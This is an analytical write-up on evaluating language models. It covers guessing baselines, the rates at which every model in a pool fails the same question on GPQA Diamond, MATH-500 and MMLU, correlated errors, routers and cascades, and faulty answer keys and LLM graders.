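A more realistic baseline would preserve the models' shared answer patterns. One could take the questions that few models solved, regrade the stored answers against a decoy key that marks a random wrong option as correct for each question, and count how many decoys at least one model picked. If that count is close to the number of these questions that at least one model answered correctly, the correct answers could easily be luck.

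A stricter rule counts a question only if the same model answers it correctly in every run. A blind guesser passes two runs with probability 1/16, so 21 guessers would still cover 74% of the questions. With five runs, they would cover only 2%. But repeated runs remove only luck that varies between runs. If a model picks option C on a question in every run for a bad reason, it still passes when C is correct.

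Shuffling the options between runs deals with a model's preference for a letter, because the correct answer moves. *The Metanym Game* instead shuffled the options once per question and gave every model the same order, which keeps the models comparable but lets a shared preference for one position affect all of them in the same way. Shuffling also can't help when a model is drawn to the wording of an option. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) trained a small model to pick answers from the options alone, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. GPQA includes measures against such shortcuts, but a model may still eliminate implausible options without being able to work out the answer.

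### Taking the options away

The most direct remedy is to remove the options, as Josef Chen did with GPQA Diamond questions. Eighteen models wrote their own answers, and a panel of five language models compared each answer with the reference and decided by majority vote. No model judged its own answers, so some answers had only four judges, and ties counted as wrong. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

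All 18 models had usable answers to 79 questions, and for ten of these (12.7%, 95% confidence interval 6.2% to 22.0%), every model was wrong. When the questions came with answer options, each question had been answered correctly by at least one model. Josef Chen concludes that the question format, not the subject, determines whether models fail on the same questions.

The two all-wrong rates aren't perfectly comparable, because the zero comes from 52 models and a smaller pool tends to leave more questions unsolved. The 11 models that were tested on both versions give a fairer comparison. Their average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%.

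Guessing explains most of the drop in the average score, from 66% to 51%, when the answer options are removed. A model that knows 51% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 63% with options. Guessing explains less of the drop in the best score, from 91% to 77%, because a model that knows 77% of the answers would reach only 83% by guessing the rest. Options must help strong models in other ways, or their free-response scores must be unfairly low.

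Chandak and colleagues describe how multiple-choice options give models an error check that free-response questions don't. Models usually work out an answer first and then look for it among the options. If it isn't there, they try again or examine each option in turn.

Unfair marking is also a serious possibility. Some questions have no definite answer without their options. An extreme example, from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), is "Which of the following statements is correct?" Others have several correct answers, only one of which was among the options. Chandak and colleagues had two people check GPQA Diamond for both problems, and both accepted 126 of the 198 questions. If Josef Chen's 79 questions are similar, about 29 of them would fail this check, and those could include all ten that no model solved.

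Removing the doubtful questions doesn't eliminate the effect of format. On the 126 that passed, Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy still fell by more than 20% without options, and the best model they tested scored 60%. They also compared formats on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. Multiple choice gave a clearly higher score there too, and 85% of its grading errors were credit for problems that the model got wrong when it had to produce its own answer. Vague questions and unreliable judges can't explain that result. These comparisons are evidence that accuracy drops without options, but they don't measure how often every model in a pool fails, so the 12.7% remains uncertain.

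The judges add to the uncertainty. Chandak and colleagues found that when recent models are given the reference answer, as Josef Chen's judges were, they agree with human graders about as well as humans agree with each other. But the all-wrong rate is sensitive to rare grading errors. When Josef Chen required all the judges to accept an answer, 19 of the 79 questions (24.1%) counted as all-wrong. When one judge was enough, three did (3.8%).

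The lenient figure is probably too low, for the same reason that guessing inflates a union. Eighteen answers and up to five judges produce as many as 90 verdicts per question. If each verdict on a wrong answer had an independent 1% chance of being mistaken, a question that no model solved would still get credit about 60% of the time with 90 verdicts. Josef Chen also started from 130 questions and left out 51 because at least one answer was missing. Models did much worse on those 51, so the full set would probably have a higher all-wrong rate. Expert review of the ten unsolved questions would show how many are hard rather than vague.

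### Faulty questions and the present top scores

The top models now score above 95% on the multiple-choice version. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, about seven questions short of a perfect score, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models, and the research group Epoch AI calls it "clearly saturated" in *rip classic benchmarks*.

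Epoch AI estimated that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions, or 16 of 198, may be invalid, according to LabIndex, a site that collects facts about benchmarks. A model that answered all the others correctly and guessed on those 16 would score about 94%. GPT-6 Astra scores higher, so either fewer questions are invalid or the model gets credit on many that are. The second is quite possible, because solvers can consistently give the "right" answer to a flawed question if the mistake in it is predictable, as an NYU blog post points out. A model may also have seen the answer key in training.

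The statistical audit found little evidence that GPQA's answer keys are unusually bad. It examined 19,164 items from several benchmarks, including 165 GPQA questions, and flagged 874. Six of those were from GPQA, while a random selection of 874 would have included seven or eight on average. The six may be hard questions with good distractors, and the method can miss a wrong key if the models give the same wrong answer.

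The union can't show whether the answer key is correct either. If the key lists the wrong option for a question, models that work out the right answer lose credit, but in a pool of 21, some other model is likely to pick the keyed option by mistake, and the question then counts as solved. GPQA Diamond could contain a dozen such questions and still have a union of 100%.

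## Sixty-seven models on MATH-500: failing together, and what a router can recover

Models rarely guess correctly when they have to write their own answers, so the all-wrong rate of a large pool is more informative on open-ended mathematics than on GPQA Diamond. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, each with a short final answer such as a number or an expression. In June 2026 Josef Chen reported results for 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models such as Llama 3.2 3B. Chen excluded "thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering, because their long responses are harder to grade by program.

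All 67 models answered 330 of the problems. The best single model got 83.6% of these right, while the union of correct answers across all the models covered 94.8%, or 11.2 points more. The grader marked every model wrong on the other 17 problems (5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%). Josef Chen concludes that the best models increasingly fail together on open-ended tasks.

### Why pairwise correlation cannot give the all-wrong rate

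Researchers usually measure how similar models' mistakes are by comparing two models at a time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the wrong options on a four-option question would agree 33% of the time. Agreement was higher between models that shared a provider or an architecture, and between more accurate models.

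Some models are nearly copies of each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the questions on one leaderboard, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Neither company has announced a connection between the two models. A near-copy adds almost nothing to the union of correct answers, so the number of models in a pool can overstate its variety. Josef Chen's pool of 67, for example, includes ten Qwen models.

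Josef Chen shows that for three or more models, the pairwise correlations don't determine the all-wrong rate, so averaging them is not a reliable way to judge whether combining the models will help. Suppose models A and B are each wrong on half of the items, independently of each other, so that the items fall into four equal groups. Model C is also wrong on half of the items, and the table gives two versions of it.

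| Share of items | Model A | Model B | Model C, version 1 | Model C, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 25% | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 25% | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 25% | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |

In version 1, C is wrong when exactly one of A and B is wrong (an "exclusive or"), so the three are never all wrong together. In version 2, C is wrong when A and B are both right or both wrong, so all three fail on the last group and the all-wrong rate is 25%. If C's errors were independent of A's and B's, C would miss half of the last group and the rate would be 12.5%.

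In all three cases, each model is wrong on 50% of the items and each pair is wrong together on 25%, which is what independence predicts, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet the union of correct answers is 100%, 75% or 87.5%, depending on the case.

A majority vote ranks the two versions of model C in the opposite order. If the questions have two options, so that wrong answers always agree, the vote scores 25% with version 1, which gives the perfect union, and 75% with version 2.

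### The predicted rate and the excess

Pairwise correlations do give a prediction if one assumes a particular form of dependence. A common choice is the Gaussian copula, which analysts of credit risk have used to estimate how often many loans default together. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, apply it to language models. Each model gets a hidden score on each problem,

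score = √ρ · *U* + √(1 − ρ) · ξ.

*U* is the ease of the problem, which all models share, and ξ is a separate random term for each model. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A model is wrong when its score falls below a threshold set to match its measured error rate. The closer ρ is to 1, the more often the models fail on the same problems.

Turkmen and colleagues use the copula to explain why adding models to an ensemble eventually stops helping. With two possible answers, equally accurate models and an unlimited number of them, even the best way of combining their answers keeps an error rate of

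Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *a*) / √ρ),

where *a* is each model's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 80% accurate, with ρ = 0.5, this comes to about 12%. On hard problems most of the models are wrong, and the correct minority can't be recognised.

Under the same assumptions, the all-wrong rate instead falls towards zero as the pool grows, because the random term gives every model some chance of solving even the hardest problem. For Josef Chen's pool, the average correlation between hidden scores is 0.78, and the copula predicts an all-wrong rate of 2.1%, or about seven of the 330 problems. Fitting each pair of models separately raises the prediction to 2.3%. A Clayton copula, which allows for more joint failure on the hardest problems, gives 2.6%. The observed rate is 5.2%, and even the lower end of its confidence interval is above all three predictions.

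An earlier version of the analysis greatly overstated the discrepancy. It used the correlation between the right-or-wrong marks, 0.53, instead of the correlation between the hidden scores, which the copula needs. A mark shows only which side of the threshold a score fell on, so marks correlate less strongly than scores. The prediction was therefore only 0.16%, and the observed rate seemed to be 32 times as high. Josef Chen reports this mistake and puts the corrected factor at about 2.5, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4.

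The factor grows with the size of the pool, from 1.0 for random pairs of models, as expected for a method fitted to pairs, to 2.5 for the full pool. Restricting the pool to one model per provider does not remove the excess. Josef Chen attributes it to problems on which all the models fail together for a common reason, which no pairwise figure can represent.

A small calculation shows how such problems can go unnoticed. Suppose every model fails on the same 3% of problems, and on the rest each model fails independently 20% of the time. The all-wrong rate for *m* models is

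*W* = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.2^*m*.

Two models fail together on 6.9% of the problems, five models on just over 3%, and all 67 on 3%. The correlation between any two models' errors is only 0.11, so a buyer comparing pairs would think the errors nearly independent. But adding more models of this kind would not bring the rate below 3%.

All 67 models may fail the same problems because those problems need a kind of mathematics that no current model can do. They may equally fail because the answer key is wrong, or because the reference answer is written in a form that the grader can't match. All the models fail together on about ten more problems than the copula predicts, so ten faulty or misgraded problems would be enough to explain the excess.

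### What the 17 problems might be

Josef Chen does not report inspecting the 17 problems. Other runs of MATH-500 give reason to doubt that all 17 are too hard. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 33 models on 21 datasets, including MATH-500 answers from 20 open models with seven to nine billion parameters. It reports the union of correct answers on random test samples of 150 problems, averaged over five samples. The table also includes Teng-Ruei Chen's 11 open models, whose answers were used earlier to separate luck from skill.

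| Pool | Problems | Answers per model | Best single model | All-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 models, including the frontier of mid-2026 | 330 | 1 | 83.6% | 5.2% |
| 11 open models | 500 | 1 | 82.6% | 8.7% |
| The same 11 open models | 500 | 30 | 82.6% | 2.0% |
| 20 open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | 150 | 1 | 95.6% | 1.3% |

The best of the 20 small models, GLM-Z1-9B, got 473 of the 500 problems right. It missed only 27, so it would score at least 91.8% on any 330 of these problems. The choice of problems therefore can't explain why all 67 models in the larger pool, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 83.6% or less. Some of the difference may be real, because GLM-Z1-9B reasons at length and Josef Chen excluded models of that type from the larger pool. Still, a nine-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be that much better at competition mathematics than every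 frontier model in the pool. Prompts, length limits or grading probably lowered the larger pool's scores.

The never-solved problems support the same conclusion. Teng-Ruei Chen's 11 models left ten of the 500 problems unsolved after 30 answers each. Even if all ten are among Josef Chen's 17 problems, a grader accepted an answer from one of these weaker models on each of the other seven.

More attempts explain part of this, as the table's two rows for these models show. The graders also differ. Teng-Ruei Chen used Math-Verify, a program that tests whether two expressions are mathematically equal, while Josef Chen used a program that extracts the boxed final answer from the response and matches it to the reference. A matching program may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, but a more flexible one may accept a wrong answer. Across 330 answers to a problem, even rarely accepting a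 wrong one could make an unsolved problem look solved.

Length limits are a less likely cause, because Josef Chen reran responses that had been cut off. He had earlier fixed a faulty grader, but that fix concerned multiple-choice letters, so it isn't evidence that mathematical expressions are handled correctly. According to the paper, its rules for extracting answers can penalise wordy models.

The choice of problems can still affect the all-wrong rate. The other 170 problems each lacked an answer from at least one model. If at least one model in the pool had solved each of them, the rate for the full benchmark would be 3.4%. If the missing answers were mostly on hard problems, as they were in the free-response GPQA test, the rate could be higher than 5.2%.

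Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern well. The same 67 models were also tested on MATH-Hard, which contains only problems from the highest difficulty level of the MATH collection. All 67 failed on 13 of its 298 problems, or 4.4%. If difficulty were the main cause, this rate should be higher than the rate on MATH-500, which mixes difficulty levels, but the two are similar. The counts are small enough that the similarity could be chance, but it could also come from a grader that misjudges certain forms of answer.

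Programming problems provide better evidence that models fail together. Josef Chen took 140 difficult contest problems and kept the 63 for which his tests accepted a known correct Python program. All eighteen models tested failed on the same five (7.9%, with a 95% interval of 2.6% to 17.6%). Those five could be solved under the same grader, because a known program had passed the tests for each. A similar check for mathematics would feed each reference answer to the grader in several equivalent forms. Chen has released the table of marks and the grading programs, so others can identify and examine the 17 problems.

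### How often automatic judges of mathematics err

Many mathematics benchmarks use a language model as the grader, because a program can't recognise every correct form of an answer. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, measured how well this works on Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician first read every problem twice. The cleaning changed 647 problem statements (14.6%) and set aside 247 problems (5.6%) that were unsuitable for a test with exact answers. Of these, 115 asked for a proof, 61 came with a picture, 54 asked for an estimate, and 25 were duplicates, empty or otherwise unusable, with a few counted in more than one group.

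Five models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems. Omni-Judge, a small model trained for this benchmark, and GPT-5 mini each graded the answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.4% with Omni-Judge and 89.9% with GPT-5 mini, which moved it from third place to first. The gap between the two judges tended to be widest on the hardest quarter of the problems, where it reached 12 points for Gemini.

The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. The benchmark was at fault in 14 cases, 11 with wrong or incomplete reference answers and three with ambiguous problems. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the others. Because the judges disagreed on only 8% of GPT-5's answers, Omni-Judge misgraded roughly 6% or 7% of all the answers, plus any that both judges got wrong.

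Omni-Judge's most common mistake was to reject answers that were equal to the reference answer but written differently. The reference answer to one problem, the height of a cone, is 1/2 + √93/6. GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number, and Omni-Judge marked it wrong.

A better judge can't fix an incorrect answer key. Another problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference lists four pairs, the largest of which are (3, 1) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85, and there are infinitely many others. GPT-5 found the complete set, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it differed from the key. A weaker solver that stopped after the first four pairs would have received credit. Omni-Judge accepted GPT-5's answer, but for a mistaken reason.

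Missing information has a similar effect. For 28 of the 61 problems with pictures, GPT-5 replied that it needed the figure to solve the problem, and the researchers confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. GPT-5 did answer one unusable problem correctly. The problem asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in none of the problems of a particular 2023 contest, which nobody could know without the contest papers. GPT-5 answered 22, perhaps because it had seen the papers in training.

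Grading mistakes can cancel out in an average score but not in a union. On GPT-5's answers, Omni-Judge was the stricter judge about 190 times and the more lenient one about 150 times, so GPT-5's two scores were only about a point apart. In a union, one mistaken acceptance is enough to earn credit for a problem, while a mistaken rejection matters only if every other model also fails or is rejected. Scattered rejections therefore have little effect on the all-wrong rate of a large pool, but rejections caused by the wording of the reference answer can raise it because they affect all the models at once.

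These error rates don't apply to MATH-500, where the problems are easier and Josef Chen's grader is a program. But they show that graders can misjudge several per cent of answers to hard mathematics, which is close to the all-wrong rate he measured.

### What routers recover

Whatever the 17 problems are, the union was 11.2 points above the best single model, and a buyer of several models would like some of that gain. Josef Chen suggests calculating the most a router could gain before building one. The lower end of the confidence interval for the all-wrong rate is 3.0%, so no router could be expected to score above 97.0%, which is 13.4 points more than the best model. If a router costs more than that gain is worth, it isn't worth training. If the grader rejected correct answers to a few problems, the calculation would make routing look less promising than it is.

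Josef Chen didn't train a router on the MATH-500 pool, because he hadn't stored the questions in a form a router could use. He instead tested four routers on the first section's easier mix of 480 questions and 15 models, where the union is 4.4 points above the best model.

| How the router chooses | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|
| Simple statistical classifier based on the words of the question | 9% |
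| Decision trees that predict whether each model will be right | −9% |
| Direct prediction of the best model | −127% |
| GPT-5 mini, given the question and a summary of each model's strengths | 0% |

A negative share means the router did worse than using the best single model for every question. GPT-5 mini chose that model every time. Josef Chen concludes that a question's text contains little information about which model will be right when the strongest ones disagree.

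The test was hard for a router to pass, however. A gain of 4.4 points on 480 questions comes from 21 questions, so a router had almost nothing to learn from. The 95% interval for the first router's share runs from −67% to 50%, which is consistent with the router being either useful or harmful.

LLMRouterBench is a much larger test. Li and colleagues compared ten routing methods, some on the 20 small models and some on 13 leading models of 2025, training each method on 70% of the questions and testing it on the rest. With the small models, the best single model averaged 68.0% over 15 datasets, the best router 71.9% and the union 91.6%, so the router closed about a sixth of the gap between the best single model and the union. With the leading models, GPT-5 averaged 66.0% over ten datasets, the best router 68.6% and the union 85.7%, so the router closed about an eighth of the gap. The commercial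 router OpenRouter, which chose from its own list of models, scored well below GPT-5.

Elaborate methods did no better than simple ones. The best router on the small models, Avengers, sorts the training questions into 64 groups by similarity and sends each new question to the model that did best on its group. It needs no neural network training. A rival with about 14 billion trainable parameters also scored 71.9%. Both fell short of the 73.1% that someone would get by using the best model for each dataset, which suggests that routers mostly learn to tell mathematics from programming or medicine. (This last figure is slightly flattering, because it picks the models by their test scores.)

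Li and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to questions that only a few models answer correctly. On the 410 test questions with at most three correct models, about 12% of the test set, Avengers chose a correct model 24.6% of the time. A random choice among 20 models would succeed at most 15% of the time on these, so the router did only modestly better than chance. Li and colleagues call these misses "model-recall failures" and see room for routers that are better at identifying the few models that answer correctly.

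Some of those specialists were probably lucky, since each model answered only once. The gap between the union and the best model also varies widely with the type of question.

| Dataset, 20 small models | Best model for the dataset | Avengers | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 93.2% | 98.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.6% | 65.2% | 79.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 59.3% | 59.3% | 97.0% |
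| EmoryNLP (naming the emotion in a line of dialogue) | 39.6% | 37.8% | 76.5% |

The gap is 3 points on MATH-500, but 38 on GPQA Diamond and 37 on EmoryNLP, where a model chooses from a short list of labels. Blind guessing would produce a union near 100% on GPQA Diamond, and no router can learn to predict which guesses will be lucky. Routers would recover a larger share of the gain if it were measured against the one-choice ceiling, but LLMRouterBench has only one answer per model on each question, which isn't enough to estimate that ceiling.

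Routing can also save money. The best router for the leading models matched GPT-5's average accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, because cheaper models could handle many of the questions.

### When answers can be checked

The case for combining models is much stronger when someone can check the answers, because no one then has to predict which model will succeed. One can ask the best model first, check its answer, and move on to the next model only if the check fails. With a perfect checker, this reaches the union. On Josef Chen's programming problems, the best of the 18 models solved 52 of 63, and the union was 58. Running the other models' programs through the same tests would recover all six additional problems.

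*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* gives a formula for what happens when the check is imperfect, or when a weighted vote takes its place. Let *r* be the share of items that only the weaker of two models solves, and *d* the share that only the stronger one solves. If the combination uses the weaker model's correct answer on a fraction α of the first group, and loses the stronger model's correct answer on a fraction γ of the second, then

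gain ≈ α*r* − γ*d*.

Suppose the stronger model solves 70% of the items and the weaker one 60%, with *r* = 10% and *d* = 20%. A combination that rescues half of the first group and damages a quarter of the second gains 5 points and loses 5. A perfect checker, with α = 1 and γ = 0, gains the full 10 points. Because *d* exceeds *r* by the difference in accuracy, a combination of unequal models must rescue a larger share of the first group than it damages of the second to beat the stronger model.

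The paper tested this on ten open models. The ordinary correlation between two models' marks explained at most 9% of the variation in how much a pair gained from being combined, even though correlation does determine how often both models in a pair fail. A version adjusted for the models' accuracies explained 67% on the dataset used to fit the formula.

Josef Chen's results show that a majority vote can do worse than its best member when the models differ in accuracy. Across all 455 possible trios from his 15 models, the vote scored on average 10 points below the best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on the easier mix. But when he chose six models of similar accuracy, three answers from different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro, and the difference was positive in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points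 and not statistically significant.

A rough check can also be valuable. In another of his experiments, the cheap GPT-5 nano answered each question five times, and the question went to Claude Opus 4.8 if the answers disagreed too much. Agreement was a good sign of correctness, ranking a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time. On questions not used to set the disagreement threshold, this cascade scored 11.4 points higher than sending the same proportion of questions to Opus at random.

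Josef Chen then added noise to the agreement signal until it was hardly better than chance. The advantage shrank from 12.1 points to 1.2, although the two models and their answers had not changed. The cascade was meant to save money, and it did not exceed Opus's accuracy. To exceed it, a system would need a check that also catches Opus's mistakes, such as a complete set of software tests or a program that verifies proofs.

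## MMLU and medical exams: wrong answer keys, graders and cut-off answers

The 67 models Josef Chen studied all missed the same 17 mathematics problems, and only inspecting the problems would show how many are hard and how many are misgraded. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) looked for grading problems in a much larger set of items that no model solved. They sent 51,689 queries to four models from Google's Gemma 4 family, ranging from about 2 to 31 billion parameters. A copy of the 26-billion-parameter model judged every response on a scale from 0 to 2, and only a 2 counted as solved.

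By this measure, no model solved 8,803 of the queries, or 17.0%.

| Source | Queries | Solved by no model |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and MBPP (short programming problems) | 420 | 0% |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 10,000 | 3.0% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 15,000 | 13.4% |
| MMLU | 9,951 | 20.5% |
| ShareGPT (messages to chatbots) | 16,318 | 27.3% |

Nearly three quarters of the 8,803 queries come from Alpaca and ShareGPT, which have no reference answers. For these, "unsolved" means only that the judge found something to criticise in all four responses. About 50 ShareGPT responses per model were empty because the conversation was too long for the model, and these automatically scored 0. The judge also has the same weights as one of the models it graded, which Garg and Sagtani acknowledge as a limitation.

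### Where the judge and the answer key disagree

MMLU and MedQA have answer keys, so Garg and Sagtani could also grade the responses by exact match. A program looked for the chosen letter in each one and compared it with the key.

| Model | MMLU, judge | MMLU, exact match | MedQA, judge | MedQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 42.4% | 53.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47.3% | 62.1% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
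| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 54.5% | 77.0% | 84.4% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.3% | 82.1% | 88.8% | 83.3% |

The judge was too strict on MMLU, where its score for the 31B model was 23.8 points below exact match. On MedQA it was too lenient with the two larger models, by up to 5.9 points. Garg and Sagtani think it rewarded complete, well-argued responses. If so, it would mark down a bare or unfinished MMLU answer with the right letter and accept a polished medical answer with the wrong one.

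Part of the gap comes from unreadable responses, which exact match leaves out and the judge scores like any other. If exact match counted them as wrong, the 31B model's MMLU score would be 77.7% and the smallest model's 46.6%. The judge's scores would then be about 19 points below exact match for the largest model and 4 points below for the smallest, instead of 24 and 11.

The same judge gave Llama 3.1 8B 65.5% on MMLU, seven points more than it gave Gemma 4 31B, a newer and much larger model. Llama is unlikely to have more of the knowledge that MMLU tests, so the judge probably marked Gemma's responses down for something other than their content. They may have been too long.

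### Answers cut off by the token limit

Garg and Sagtani limited responses to 256 tokens on MMLU, which cut off 65% of them, and to 512 tokens on MedQA, which cut off 57%. The judge usually scored cut-off responses 0 or 1, and often did so even when the model had already found the right answer.

The exact-match program found no letter in 5.4% to 12.4% of MMLU responses, depending on the model, and in 0.6% to 5.2% of MedQA responses. The smallest model had the most unreadable responses. Some models answered in prose without naming a letter, but most of the unreadable MMLU responses had been cut off. The token limit and the answer format are therefore not separate causes, and their effects can't be added together.

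Far more responses were cut off than were unreadable, so the program must have found a letter in most of the cut-off ones. Some of these may have given the answer first and then explained it. In others, the program may have taken a letter from the middle of the reasoning, which would make the exact-match scores partly wrong too.

Garg and Sagtani do not work out how many of the 8,803 unsolved queries each problem accounts for. The most direct test would be to rerun those queries with a higher limit.

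### The corrected rates count one model's errors

Garg and Sagtani report an "exact-match-implied" rate of unsolved questions alongside the judge's figures, 17.9% for MMLU and 16.7% for MedQA. These rates are the error rates of the best single model, the 31B model. They include questions that the 31B model missed but a smaller model answered correctly, which belong in the union of correct answers.

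| | Best model's errors, judge | All-wrong rate, judge | Best model's errors, exact match | All-wrong rate, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.7% | 20.5% | 17.9% | not reported |
| MedQA | 11.2% | 3.0% | 16.7% | not reported |

Exact match marks 16.7% of the best model's MedQA answers wrong, 5.5 points more than the 11.2% the judge marks wrong. Garg and Sagtani instead compare the 16.7% with 3.0%, a gap of 13.7 points, and conclude that the judge understated how much of MedQA is unsolvable. The two figures aren't comparable, because 3.0% is the share of questions that all four models failed, while 16.7% is the share that one model failed.

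Excluding unreadable responses, the true all-wrong rates can't exceed 17.9% and 16.7%, and they are probably much lower. If the three smaller models had guessed blindly on every question the 31B model missed, each of those questions would have stayed unsolved with probability 0.75³, or 42%, giving all-wrong rates of about 7.5% and 7%. The real rates could be higher, because models share wrong answers, or lower, because the smaller models know some of the answers. Garg and Sagtani could calculate the real rates from the answer letters they had already extracted.

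They also conclude that published estimates of what routing can gain are substantially inflated, but their own figures are mixed. Grading with the answer key instead of the judge raises the gain from using the largest model rather than the smallest from 15.9 to 28.9 points on MMLU, but lowers it from 50.7 to 40.4 on MedQA.

### What DeepSeek V3 solved

Garg and Sagtani then gave DeepSeek V3, a larger model from another developer, 1,155 of the queries that no Gemma model had solved. It solved 46.7% of those from MMLU and 36.2% of those from MedQA. If these queries are typical of the unsolved ones, adding DeepSeek V3 to the pool would lower the share of queries that the judge marks wrong for every model from 20.5% to about 11% on MMLU and from 3.0% to about 2% on MedQA.

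Garg and Sagtani take this as confirmation that a model's training determines which MMLU questions it can't solve. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that many of the never-solved queries were solvable. DeepSeek V3 may know things that Gemma doesn't, but it may also write shorter answers or use a style that the judge prefers. The judge withheld full marks from many correct Gemma answers, so Gemma had probably already answered some of these queries correctly. Chance also contributes, since a random guess matches the answer key a quarter of the time. Running Gemma again on the same queries with a higher token limit would show how much of the 46.7% is unrelated to what DeepSeek V3 knows.

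### Faulty questions in MMLU

A better grader would not help when a question's answer key is wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They called the checked set MMLU-Redux and estimated from it that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty.

| Fault | Share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| The question is unclear or lacks information | 2.47% |
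| More than one option is correct | 1.54% |
| The key marks the wrong option | 1.42% |
| No option is correct | 0.62% |
| The options are unclear | 0.44% |

The faults are concentrated in a few subjects. The experts rejected 57 of the 100 virology questions, 33 of them because the marked answer was wrong, and found 21 wrong answers in the college chemistry key. They found no faults in nine subjects. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all the virology questions and 93% on those that passed the check. Counting only the questions that passed moved it from 16th place to a tie for first.

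A perfect solver would lose less than the full 6.49%, because it would still have a good chance of matching the answer key on many faulty questions. In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a benchmark on British public health advice, a manual review of 800 questions found 5.5% invalid or ambiguous. Most of these had two equally good answers, including the keyed one, so the paper puts the expected top score at about 97%.

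A similar calculation for MMLU gives a top score of 95% to 97%. It assumes that a perfect solver gets no credit where the key is wrong or no option is correct, and half credit where several options are correct. On unclear questions, the solver is assumed to score somewhere between blind guessing and perfect. The union of correct answers from a large pool of models could be higher still, as on GPQA Diamond.

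Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorised the answers. A simpler explanation is that many of the faulty questions have more than one correct option, so a model can give the keyed answer by reasoning correctly. In their breakdown, this is true of 11 of the 18 faulty law questions and 9 of the 13 faulty logic questions.

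### Re-cleaned "platinum" benchmarks

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, ran leading models on samples from 15 older benchmarks and checked every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the answer key if that was the only error, and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They call the revised sets "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

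Of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 26 were removed and one had its answer key corrected. One question mentions ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. A high school mathematics question from MMLU asks about a curve but omits its equations.

Vendrow and colleagues read the questions in these older benchmarks, which had stopped separating the best models. Faulty questions accounted for 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP, another set of word problems, and 48% on GSM8K, but only 10% on Winograd, which tests what a pronoun refers to, and 5% on MMLU's high school mathematics. Many people had assumed that faulty questions explained the remaining errors on all of them. Scores can level off below 100% because the questions are faulty or because the models still make real mistakes, and someone has to read the questions to find out which.

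Their method misses any faulty question that every model answers as keyed. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found 16 more faulty questions in GSM8K. Models that do well on the whole benchmark should do better on each sound question. They flagged questions where this pattern was weak or reversed, using 40 to 91 models per benchmark, and reviewers then read the 50 most suspicious. On the benchmark with the most faults, 42 of the 50 were faulty.

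Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the flagged questions from MedQA and two medical subjects in MMLU. According to one MMLU key, blood lactate falls during intense exercise. Other questions refer to a missing photograph or chart. MMLU-Redux had recorded only one fault per 100 questions in each of the two MMLU subjects. Either the statistical flags led reviewers to faults that the random sample had missed, or the two groups of experts applied different standards.

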